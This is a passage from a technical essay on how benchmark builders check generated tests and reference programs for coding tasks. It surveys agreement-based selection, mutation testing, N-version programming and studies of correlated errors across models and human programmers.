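| 114 external | Qwen2.5 | 11.58 | 2.12 | 9.46 |
| 114 external | Qwen3.5 | 12.57 | 2.18 | 10.39 |

Most of the apparent gain came from bad tests, typically ones whose inputs mutation had made invalid. The reference program still returns an output for these inputs, and when the wrong programs return a different one, the test is counted as catching them.

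Adding a second accepted program cut the apparent gains to between 3.60 and 4.32 points, and adding a third program cut them to between 1.11 and 2.38. These checks take modest compute, since running existing programs takes far less than generating new ones. After the audit, asking the model for tests two more times beat mutation by 6.01 to 18.83 points, so a builder who trusted the single reference could have put effort into the wrong method.

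### Reading the disputed inputs

A panel can disagree about a valid input. To find out how often disputed inputs are invalid, two doctoral students in software engineering reviewed 300 of the 1,110. They saw the statement, the examples and the input, but not the programs' outputs, how the input was produced or each other's verdicts. After weighting the sample to represent all the disputed inputs, Liang and colleagues estimate that both reviewers would call 94.41% of them invalid and 3.60% valid.

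The exceptions were 18 of the 300 inputs, which both reviewers called valid. The reviewers also worked out the right answer for each. Their answers supported the reference in 13 cases and another program on the panel in one, and the remaining four were unclear. So for most of these inputs, the original test was correct and an accepted program gave a wrong answer.

Both reviewers judged only 2.42% of the disputed inputs from mutation to be valid, compared with 27.91% of those from repeated requests to the model. The second figure is rough because it is based on only 50 inputs. A builder who deletes every disputed test probably loses little when the inputs come from mutation. When a model wrote the inputs directly, some of the deleted tests will be ones a benchmark needs, because they are valid and hard enough to make a program that the platform had accepted fail.

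Larger panels increase this loss. If three programs each handle a hard input correctly 90% of the time, and their errors are independent, all three are right on only about 73% of such inputs, and requiring all three to agree would discard the rest.

Neither reviewer ever chose the label "ambiguous", probably because contest statements spell out their rules at length. A one-sentence statement like the one in the running example should produce many more disputes in which no program is wrong.

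### Agreement among generated programs and tests

A newly written problem has no accepted programs, so the easiest substitute is to have a model write many programs and look for agreement among them. Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2022) introduced a well-known way of doing this in *CODET*. They wanted to choose the best of many generated solutions, but the same procedure can choose a reference solution.

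The model writes a batch of programs and, separately, a batch of tests. CodeT runs every program on every test and puts programs that pass exactly the same tests into one group. Each group gets the score

$$\text{score} = \text{number of programs in the group} \times \text{number of tests they pass}$$

and CodeT takes any program from the group with the highest score. In Chen and colleagues' example, the task is to return the square of a number. Two programs pass the same three tests, which gives them a score of 6. A third program passes four tests but stands alone, so it scores 4 and loses. Passing more tests is not enough, because a wrong program can pass wrong tests.

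The method rests on two assumptions, which Chen and colleagues state openly. The model must produce its programs and tests independently, and wrong programs must be varied enough that two of them seldom behave alike. The running example shows what happens otherwise. Say the statement asks for the second largest distinct value, and the model writes five programs and four tests:

| Test | Three copies of `sorted(xs)[-2]` | Two copies of `sorted(set(xs))[-2]` |
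|---|---|---|
| `[3, 9, 5]` gives 5 | Pass | Pass |
| `[1, 2, 3]` gives 2 | Pass | Pass |
| `[5, 5, 3]` gives 5 | Pass | Fail |
| `[5, 5, 3]` gives 3 | Fail | Pass |
| Score | 3 × 3 = 9 | 2 × 3 = 6 |

The wrong group wins because the model overlooked "distinct" more often than it noticed it.

In 2022, the method raised the accuracy of code-davinci-002, then OpenAI's strongest coding model, from 47.0% to 65.8% on HumanEval. Grouping the programs by their outputs alone, without generated expected answers, reached 55.1%, so the expected answers added 10.7 percentage points. On the much harder CodeContests problems, accuracy rose only from 0.7% to 2.1%.

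Those numbers come from older models, and the benefit for newer ones is smaller and less even. *Inference-Time Code Selection via Symbolic Equivalence Partitioning* (Cho, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reran CodeT with ten programs per problem. CodeT raised the accuracy of the open model gpt-oss-20b on HumanEval+ from 82.0% to 86.4%, but that of Qwen3-14B on LiveCodeBench only from 83.0% to 83.2%. At least one of Qwen3-14B's ten programs was correct on 92.2% of the LiveCodeBench problems, but selecting by agreement did not always find a correct one.

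Cho and colleagues' method uses symbolic execution, in which a solver treats the input as an unknown and searches for a value that makes two programs behave differently. In one case, ten programs had all passed the problem's public examples, but the solver found that on the list 0, 0, -1 one program returned 0 and another returned 1. A benchmark builder could use such inputs to find where the reference or the problem statement needs attention. The search has a time limit, so two programs that it fails to separate may still differ.

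Before forming groups, the method also discards any program that fails the public examples. Across seven models, this step reduced the total number of cases in which the largest group was mostly wrong from 64 to 35 on HumanEval+ and from 151 to 78 on LiveCodeBench. A few public examples can help this much because they come from outside the model.

*Reducing Hallucinations in LLM-Generated Code via Semantic Triangulation* (2025) describes a contest problem on which a wrong program is more common among a model's samples than the correct one, so a vote would choose the wrong program. Asking the model for another kind of check doesn't necessarily help. When the model wrote a formal condition that a correct output should meet, the condition contained the same flaw.

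### Using agreement to filter tests

Taherkhani and colleagues' ConVerTest method reverses CodeT's idea by using the winning program to decide which tests to keep. It has no access to a known solution.

In ConVerTest, the model first writes test stubs, which contain an input and a function call but no expected answer. It then completes each stub several times, and ConVerTest keeps the most common completion. Separately, the model drafts a program, writes questions about possible faults in it, answers them and revises the draft. It repeats this process to produce several candidate programs. ConVerTest groups them as CodeT does, but scores each group by the number of tests passed times the square root of the number of programs, so that a large group of mediocre programs counts for less. It then uses a program from the highest-scoring group as the reference and drops the tests that fail on it.

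The table gives the share of tests that were valid, meaning they passed on the benchmark's real solution, which ConVerTest had no access to. LBPP is a set of 161 handwritten Python problems.

| Benchmark | Model | Tests written in one step | After voting on the answers | After the program check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BigCodeBench-Hard | Qwen3-Coder | 62% | 76% | 91% |
| BigCodeBench-Hard | Gemma | 35% | 51% | 90% |
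| BigCodeBench-Hard | GPT-5 mini | 61% | 72% | 86% |
| LBPP | Qwen3-Coder | 54% | 73% | 88% |
| LBPP | Gemma | 38% | 53% | 84% |
| LBPP | GPT-5 mini | 70% | 77% | 84% |

The final check kept between 89% and 96% of the valid tests, so its accuracy did not come from discarding nearly every test. It also produced much of the improvement by itself. When the team removed the voting, the stubs and the self-questioning, the check still raised Qwen3-Coder's share on BigCodeBench-Hard from 62% to 86%.

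This is a real improvement for a method with no outside source of truth, and it suggests that a model's errors are less uniform than in the worst case. It is still not accurate enough for a benchmark. If one test in ten is wrong, about 65% of items with ten tests contain at least one wrong test, or fewer if the errors cluster.

Taherkhani and colleagues also sorted 100 invalid tests by cause. The largest group, 28%, expected behaviour that the description did not specify, and another 15% reflected a misunderstanding of the function's logic. A further 12% were invalid because the description was ambiguous or incomplete. ConVerTest discards such tests, but a benchmark builder should read them, because choosing different tests will not fix the description.

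### A fast program against a slow one

Zhou and colleagues, whose validators were described earlier, also use a second program when creating new contest problems. A model takes an existing problem, changes some of its conditions, and writes a new problem statement and two solutions. One solution is fast enough to meet the contest's time limit. The other tries every possibility, which is far too slow for large inputs but leaves little room for mistakes in the algorithm.

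AutoCode generates tests that include all the small cases and runs both programs on them. It accepts the problem only if a checker finds the two outputs consistent on every test that the slow program finishes in time. Zhou and colleagues report that this comparison filtered out 27% of problems as error-prone and raised the share of correct reference solutions from 86% to 94%.

If the 27% is a share of all the proposed problems, the comparison discards 27 of every 100. Of those 100, 14 start with a wrong reference. About four of these are among the 73 problems that remain, so the comparison removes roughly ten. The other 17 or so discarded problems had a correct reference, and presumably failed because the slow program was wrong or the problem was malformed in some other way. Losing them to remove the ten wrong references is worthwhile when the problems are generated, since a model can always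 write more.

The slow program can't confirm answers on large inputs, where a fast program may fail because a number becomes too large for the space reserved for it. Programs that use different algorithms can also be based on the same misreading of the problem statement. For example, `sorted(xs)[-2]` and a program that deletes one copy of the largest number and returns the largest of the rest both wrongly return 5 for the list 5, 5, 3. If one model writes both programs, it can overlook the word "distinct" both times, and the programs can then agree on every small input without revealing the mistake.

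### Separately written programs that fail together

The worry about shared mistakes is older than language models. Engineers of safety-critical systems proposed N-version programming, in which several teams write the same program and the system follows the majority. The case for this method depends on the teams making different mistakes. Some engineers also proposed testing such software by comparing the versions' outputs, as with Davis and Weyuker's pseudo-oracle, and trusting any output on which two versions agreed.

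Knight and Leveson tested the assumption in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986). They gave one specification to 27 students at two universities and told them not to discuss it. The program had to decide from simulated radar data whether to launch an interceptor missile. Each student's version first had to pass a different set of 200 random tests, so that the tests would not remove the same faults from all of them. The researchers then ran every version on a million further inputs and compared the results with those of a 28th program, which they had carefully checked.

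The versions were very reliable. Six never failed, and the worst was right more than 99% of the time. To see how often they should fail together by chance, let $p_i$ be the failure rate of version $i$. If failures are independent, the probability that more than one version fails on an input is

$$P_{\text{more}} = 1 - \prod_i (1-p_i) - \sum_i p_i \prod_{j \ne i} (1-p_j)$$

If versions fail independently, multiplying their chances of success gives the chance that none fails on a given input, and adding up each version's chance of being the only one to fail gives the chance that exactly one does. The remaining probability is the chance of a joint failure, in which two or more versions fail on the same input. Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026) calculates that this would produce about 127 joint failures over a million inputs. Knight and Leveson observed 1,255, including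 two inputs on which eight versions failed.

Four students had compared the cosines of two angles instead of the angles themselves. The two comparisons are equivalent in exact arithmetic, but the program compared numbers with limited precision, so borderline cases came out differently. More than one student also checked whether three points lie on a line by looking at the angle they form, but overlooked one of the two possible angles, 0 and 180 degrees. In Knight and Leveson's opinion, none of the shared faults came from a defect in the specification, which an earlier experiment had already helped to clean up. People make mistakes in the same places because some parts of a problem are harder than others.

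The experiment covered one small program and used students, and the paper did not conclude that multiple versions are useless. Its count is also stricter than a benchmark builder needs, because it includes inputs on which two versions failed in different ways, and comparing outputs would have caught those failures.

### The same experiment with coding agents

Forty years later, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026), in *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, repeated the experiment with AI agents in place of students. They used the original specification with five agent systems, 23 models and three programming languages. Of 69 attempts, 48 passed the 200 entry tests, and 27 of those never failed on the million inputs. If the 48 programs had failed independently, about 115 joint failures would have been expected, but there were 429.

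The ratio depends heavily on how many versions there are and how often each fails. Among the agents' Pascal programs alone, for example, it was 155. The agents' lower overall ratio, roughly four compared with ten for the students, therefore doesn't show that agents are more independent than people.

The shared errors are more informative. Part of the task is to decide whether three points fit inside a circle of a given size. Many agents computed the circle that passes through all three points, although a smaller one can often enclose them. If the points lie almost on a line, the circle through them is far larger than the smallest enclosing circle, whose diameter is the distance between the outer two points. The mistake appeared in all three languages and under several agent systems. Of the 146 pairs of programs in different languages where both programs failed at least once, 81 pairs failed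 on exactly the same inputs.

Voting still helped: across all 17,296 groups of three programs that Ron and colleagues tried, the average number of failures was 131, compared with 387 for a single program. The worst case fell from 10,469 failures to 419, because two programs can easily outvote an isolated bad one. But nearly a third of the groups still failed, almost always, it seems, on the same 419 inputs. When two of the three programs share the circle error, the majority answer is wrong.

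### Errors shared across language models

One specification can't show how common such overlaps are. *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code* covers 224 contest problems and twelve models, and measures how much a majority vote improves results compared with the improvement expected if programs failed independently. The vote achieves 27% of the expected improvement with three programs from the same model and 44% with three from a mixture of models. With five programs, the figures are 24% and 44%, so more votes don't make up for shared errors.

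Other sources of variety helped little. Mixing kinds of prompt gave 44%, compared with 41% when all three programs came from the same kind, and even an instruction to be unconventional hardly mattered. Mixing programming languages raised the figure from 37% to 44%. The overlap was also stronger on edge cases, such as inputs of the largest permitted size, than on ordinary inputs, although edge cases are where a builder most needs an independent check.

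The choice of models matters more. The study scores each pair of programs by how many standard deviations their shared failures exceed the number expected by chance. GPT-OSS and Gemini 2.0 Flash averaged 0.80, while two weaker models, Claude 3 Haiku and DeepSeek-Coder-V2, averaged 2.40. In general, the stronger models had more distinctive failures.

Evidence from outside programming suggests the opposite of that last finding. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) compared more than 350 models, most of them on multiple-choice questions. On one leaderboard, when two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% for random guessing. Models from the same company agreed more often, but so did accurate models from different companies. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that missed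 a question picked the same wrong option 87% of the time. A vote among the study's 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions and the best single model on 90.5%, although at least one model was right on 98.4%.

These percentages don't apply to code, because a multiple-choice question offers only a few wrong answers, often including a deliberately tempting one, while a program can go wrong in many more ways. The disagreement about strong models is harder to dismiss, though it may come from the measures, since Kim and colleagues count identical wrong answers and the programming study counts failures on the same test, whatever the output. Until someone measures how often current models produce identical wrong outputs on code, a benchmark builder shouldn't assume that two leading models will make different mistakes.

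### Which programs to compare

No experiment has compared people, different models and repeated samples on the same problems, so any ranking is partly a judgement. Separately written human programs rank first. In Liang and colleagues' audit, adding one such program exposed most of the bad tests. *Rethinking Verification for LLM Code Generation* (2025) also found that models' coding errors are tightly clustered while human errors are spread out, which makes two people less likely to share a given mistake. People can still make the same mistakes, as Knight and Leveson's students did. Human programs are free for old contest problems, though models may have written some of the recent submissions.

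Programs from different models come next, and they are usually the best a builder can get for a new problem. It helps to choose models from different companies and to check, on problems with known answers, how often they fail together. Like a test writer, each model should see only the problem statement, not the reference solution.

Repeated samples from one model come last. They catch slips that the model makes on some attempts but not others, and ConVerTest's results suggest such slips are common. Asking for a brute-force version catches more. Repeated samples are weakest when the model misreads the statement the same way every time. A builder who has only these samples would gain most from adding a few examples worked by a person who has read only the statement, including one with a duplicate in the list.

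## Checking that the tests reject wrong programs

When several independent programs agree on an answer, a test that expects that answer is probably right, but their agreement doesn't show that the test can reject a wrong program. For example, `assert True` passes on the reference and every other program, correct or wrong. A builder has to run each test on wrong programs to find out whether it rejects any of them.

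### Three assertions and four programs

In the running example, three assertions for "return the second largest number in a list" survived the filter. Four other programs do as follows on them:

| Program | `second_largest([1, 2, 3]) == 2` | `second_largest([5, 5, 3]) == 3` | `second_largest([2, 1]) in (1, 2)` |
|---|---|---|---|
| `max(xs)` | Fails | Fails | Passes |
| `min(xs)` | Fails | Passes | Passes |
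| `xs[1]` | Passes | Fails | Passes |
| `sorted(xs)[-2]` | Passes | Fails | Passes |

The test on 2, 1 rejects none of the four programs, though it would catch one that crashed or returned 7. The test on 5, 5, 3 rejects three, so a builder who only counted rejections would rate it best. But that test is the ill-posed one, and it rejects `sorted(xs)[-2]` unfairly.

Deleting that test would let through `xs[1]`, which returns the second number in the list and is wrong on any reading. The small item's original test, `second_largest([3, 9, 5]) == 5`, avoids both problems. It too rejects three programs, `max(xs)`, `min(xs)` and `xs[1]`, but all three are wrong, and it accepts `sorted(xs)[-2]`.

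Weak tests like the one on 2, 1 are a known problem. Mughal and Bilal reviewed 83 studies and found that 38 reported weak or missing assertions, while 11 reported assertions strict enough to reject correct behaviour. They caution that researchers may report a fault less often than it occurs.

Software can flag some weak assertions by their form. For ProgramBench, Yang and colleagues used a linter, a tool that scans code for suspicious patterns. It flagged tests that checked only a program's exit code, looked for a short piece of text in the output, or accepted any of several results, as the test on 2, 1 does. An agent then had to revise the flagged tests. But a linter can't detect a poorly chosen input, so it would not flag the small item's test on 10, 20, 30, 40, which `xs[-2]` passes.

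### Mutants

Mutants are the cheapest wrong programs, because a tool can make them from the reference automatically. Changing the -2 in `sorted(set(xs))[-2]` to -1 gives a program that returns the largest number, and changing it to 0 gives one that returns the smallest. Testers say that a test kills a mutant when the mutant fails it, and they rate a suite by its mutation score:

$$\text{mutation score} = \frac{\text{mutants that fail at least one test}}{\text{mutants that behave differently from the original}}$$

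The denominator leaves out equivalent mutants, which differ from the original in text but not in behaviour. For example, changing `[-2]` to `[-2:][0]` makes no difference on any list with at least two distinct numbers, so no valid test can kill that mutant. *Large Language Models for Multi-Lingual Equivalent Mutant Detection* (2026) points out that even a perfect suite scores below 100% if these mutants are counted.

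No general procedure can decide whether a mutant is equivalent. Papers disagree about how much this matters. *Beyond Rule-Based Mutation Testing* (Kiele, Saad and colleagues, 2026) cites estimates that 5% to 20% of mutants are equivalent, while *Boosting LLMs for Mutation Generation* (2026) treats the share as negligible and leaves them in.

Mutation scores can also be misleading for benchmarks, because every change in behaviour counts as an error. Removing `set` from the reference gives `sorted(xs)[-2]`, which behaves differently but still satisfies the statement. The test on 5, 5, 3 raises the score by killing this mutant. If the reference has a bug, a mutant may even fix it, and tests then raise the score by rejecting a correct program.

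*Do Coverage and Mutation Scores of LLM-Generated Test Suites Correlate* (2026) examined test suites written by 11 models and found that mutation scores can indicate how well a suite detects real bugs when the code under test can reasonably be assumed bug-free. That assumption is risky for a reference that a model has just written.

The kind of mutant also matters. Kiele and colleagues gave five models a problem statement, its reference solution and its original tests, and asked each to add one subtle bug that those tests would miss but other valid inputs would expose. Each model had one attempt and could not run code. For comparison, the team generated mutants with models that were not given the tests and with mutmut, a tool that changes code by fixed rules. The table shows the share of mutants that passed the original tests but failed the larger EvalPlus suites.

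| Source of the mutants | HumanEval | MBPP |
|---|---|---|
| mutmut | 4.4% | 5.7% |
| Models that did not see the tests | 12.2% | 23.0% |
| Models that saw the tests | 87.7% | 79.1% |

A builder using mutmut would have found few gaps in HumanEval's tests, while a model searching for them usually found one. A high mutation score is therefore weak evidence that the tests are good if the mutants are easy to kill. The 87.7% may slightly overstate the number of real bugs, because the EvalPlus suites record what the reference returns, so a mutant that follows another reasonable reading of a vague problem statement would also count as a fault.

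### Programs that solvers really got wrong

Contest archives contain wrong programs that contestants actually submitted. *Competition-Level Code Generation with AlphaCode* (2022) describes the best-known early attempt to stop such programs from passing. The AlphaCode team made new tests for CodeContests by altering existing inputs, for example by adding 1 to a number or swapping characters. They kept an altered input only if 30 correct solutions all gave the same output. Adding these tests and removing poorly tested problems raised the average number of tests per problem from 12.4 to 203.7.

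For its validation and test problems, the team also required at least five hidden or generated tests with at least two different expected outputs. Otherwise, a program that always printed "YES" could have solved a problem whose expected outputs were all "YES". This is a very weak check, since it excludes only programs that print the same output for every input.

The resulting fall from 62% to 4% is in the share of accepted programs that were wrong, which differs from the wrong acceptance rate defined earlier. The team took 50 problems that one of its models had solved and read one accepted program for each, so 4% means two programs. A further 42% gave correct answers but were too slow for the contest's limits. Agreement among 30 solutions also did little to guarantee that inputs were valid, since Wang and colleagues later judged about a third of the altered inputs invalid.

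Randomly altered inputs expose a wrong program only by chance. On contest platforms, competitors can "hack" a rival's program by reading it and constructing an input that makes it fail. CodeHacker, the system by Shi and colleagues whose validators and checkers were described earlier, uses a model to hack submissions that pass a benchmark's tests but fail the contest's official tests.

The model can run the target on small inputs to confirm a suspicion, for example that it mishandles a network in two separate pieces. It can then write a program that generates a much larger input of the same kind. A validator must first accept the input, and the standard solution, not the model, then produces the expected output. Even with these tools, DeepSeek V3.2, the most successful model, broke only 65% of its targets, and only 24% when it answered without extended reasoning.

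On 2,000 problems, adding these inputs to CodeContests+ had the following effect:

| Kind of problem | Wrong programs accepted | Correct programs rejected |
|---|---|---|
| One right answer | 14.28% before, 3.69% after | 3.98% before, 4.14% after |
| Several right answers | 15.96% before, 3.95% after | 3.38% before, 3.62% after |

The tests became much better at rejecting wrong programs, while rejections of correct programs rose very slightly. Shi and colleagues attribute that rise to bugs that the platform had missed. The gain would probably be smaller on new submissions, because the model apparently wrote its inputs to break programs from this same pool. Five model configurations scored 1.7 to 3.5 percentage points lower on the resulting benchmark.

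When Shi and colleagues removed invalid inputs from the original tests, the share of wrong programs rejected fell from 82.18% to 82.08%. A few wrong programs had failed only on inputs that the problem forbids.

### Requiring a pattern of passes and failures

SWE-bench's before-and-after rule requires each test for a fix to fail on the unrepaired code. This wrong program is usually easy to reject because it contains no attempt at a fix. Several designs from 2026 add programs that are nearly right, and some also add correct programs that the tests must accept.

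In *SWE-ABS*, Yu, Cao and colleagues (2026) had a model write additional tests for SWE-bench Verified, and then variants of the gold patch that passed the original tests. Three models voted on whether each variant was equivalent to the gold patch. If the tests rejected an equivalent variant, a model loosened them, and if they accepted a non-equivalent one, it added tests.

The team then collected 11,041 patches from the 30 leading agents that had passed the original tests. The new tests rejected 2,184 of these patches (19.8%), and the top agent's score fell from 78.8% to 62.2%. By checking patches that had passed, the team found lenient tests that OpenAI's audit of failed problems would tend to miss.

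Yu and colleagues inspected all 500 items by hand and found that in 53 the new tests unfairly enforced details of the gold patch. They corrected those tests before computing the results above. Without those 53 items, the new tests still rejected 1,683 patches, so most of the effect doesn't depend on the corrections.

Yu and colleagues' main example is debatable. The task is to pass a database password to another program through an environment variable, which can hold only text. The gold patch converts the password to text first. A new test supplies a number as the password and rejects 25 patches that skip the conversion. But the paper's summary of the issue doesn't mention non-text passwords, so a solver might reasonably not have handled them.

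He, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *SWE-Gate*, avoid this kind of dispute by stating the extra requirement and testing it separately. They take these requirements from code reviews, where maintainers often ask for more than a working fix. In one item, exporting an unsupported type of data should raise an error, and the added constraint is that the error message must name the type. Each item needs four versions of the program, with this pattern of results:

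| Version of the program | Functional test | Constraint test |
|---|---|---|
| Original code | Passes | Not required |
| Code with a planted bug | Fails | Not required |
| Repair that breaks the constraint | Passes | Fails |
| Gold repair | Passes | Passes |

The repair that breaks the constraint raises the error but leaves out the name of the type. It passes the functional test, which shows that this test does not also enforce the constraint. It fails the constraint test, which shows that the constraint test can reject a program that otherwise works. The gold repair passes both tests, so a solver can satisfy both.

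SWE-Gate has 303 such items. Four models were given the constraint in words and produced 644 repairs that passed the functional tests. Of these repairs, 221 (34%) broke the constraint.

The pattern's weakness is that only one program has to pass the constraint test, and the same agent wrote both. A test fitted to the gold repair's exact wording would satisfy every row. He et al. rely on review to catch such tests. A model rejects items whose constraint tests enforce behaviour that the description doesn't state, and people then inspect every remaining item.

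### Correct programs that differ from the reference

Rejecting a different but correct program shows that a test is fitted to the reference. *SpecGuardBench* (Zhong, Chen and colleagues, 2026) generated programs for this check by splitting the specifications of features in 13 Python projects into single requirements. For each requirement, a model wrote a program that violated it but met the others and still passed the feature's original tests. A second model had to confirm the violation.

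Each of these programs can check both that tests reject wrong code and that they accept valid alternatives. Suppose `second_largest` had to count repeated numbers once and also leave the caller's list unchanged. A test of the list requirement should reject a version that handles duplicates correctly but sorts the list in place, while a test of the duplicates requirement should accept it.

In each of the benchmark's 291 tasks, an agent sees one requirement and a correct reference program, then writes test inputs and assertions. Zhong and colleagues call the tests faithful if they reject the program that violates the requirement and accept the reference and all the valid alternatives.

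| Model | Rejects the violating program | Rejects a correct program | Faithful |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6-sol | 81.8% | 23.0% | 61.9% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 65.3% | 20.6% | 50.2% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 66.7% | 26.8% | 45.0% |
| GLM-5.3 | 74.2% | 15.1% | 62.9% |

GPT-5.6-sol caught violations on about 22 more tasks than GLM-5.3, but it also rejected correct programs on about 23 more, and their overall scores were level. GPT-5.6-sol would have scored well ahead on a benchmark that counted only the planted faults each model caught.

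When Zhong and colleagues replaced the agents' inputs with ones known to expose the violation, most of the missed violations still went undetected for three of the four models. The assertions were too weak to reject the wrong result.

On 100 of the tasks, the team also showed the agents the violating program as the reference. The share of faithful results fell by 19 to 31 percentage points, and the tests rejected the correct implementation on 12% to 41% of tasks, compared with a previous range of 0% to 15%. This matches the earlier experiments in which test writers copied the faults in the code they saw.

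One violating program and a few alternatives are still a small sample. *SWEPATCHTEST* (Lu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) uses 27,749 correct and 54,830 incorrect patches, all written by coding agents, for 619 repository tasks. That is an average of about 45 correct and 89 incorrect patches per task. Twelve combinations of model and agent wrote tests for each task. Under the strictest measure, a test suite succeeds only if it satisfies the before-and-after rule, accepts every correct patch and rejects every incorrect one.

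GPT-5.6-sol's test suites satisfied the before-and-after rule on 59.29% of tasks but met the full standard on only 9.21%, the highest share for any of the twelve models. On average, they rejected 88.57% of incorrect patches, more than any other model's suites, but accepted only 50.20% of correct ones. Claude Opus 4.8's suites rejected 74.12% of incorrect patches and accepted 76.47% of correct ones, but met the full standard on only 5.49% of tasks.

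A test suite fails the full standard if it misjudges even one of about 130 patches, and the team had removed tasks on which the before-and-after rule was easy to satisfy. The figures are therefore a poor measure of how bad a typical test is, but they do show that the before-and-after rule accepts many suites that misjudge other patches.

Some of the misjudgements may be errors in the benchmark, because Lu and colleagues label patches by the official tests. In one task, a setting in the web server Caddy should accept several network addresses. A GPT-5.6-sol test allowed the addresses in any order, so it accepted a patch that the official tests reject for its order. The same test required an error when the setting was empty, so it rejected a patch that the official tests accept. The issue specifies neither behaviour. Requiring the error was unfair, but allowing any order may have been fairer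 than the official tests.

### A check with sixteen broken programs

A builder without an archive of submissions can write a few wrong programs by hand. Gozel (2026), in *Commit-first LLM judging inherits the judge's own errors*, did this to validate the hidden tests for four small Python tasks. The sixteen wrong programs included some with precomputed answers, some that suppressed errors and some with mistakes at boundaries. The hidden tests rejected fifteen of them and accepted the reference solutions. Gozel also found that the hidden tests for one task did not cover error handling, and added the missing check.

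The program that escaped sorts the caller's list in place. One test was meant to catch this, but its list was already in order, so sorting it changed nothing. In the running example, the same mistake would look like this:

```python
xs = [1, 2, 3]
second_largest(xs)
assert xs == [1, 2, 3]    # passes even if the function sorts xs
```

For each hidden test, Gozel also checked whether some known wrong program fails it while passing every test the solver can see. Twelve of the thirteen met this condition. The exception was the test with the sorted list, which every program passed, including the wrong ones.

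To check whether the hidden tests were fair, Gozel looked for a sentence in the task's specification that justified each one, and found none for two of them. One required a particular kind of error for certain inputs. The other was the test with the sorted list, which checked that the list was left unchanged, although the specification didn't require it. Replacing that list with an unsorted one would have caught the sixteenth program, but it would also have rejected programs that met the specification.
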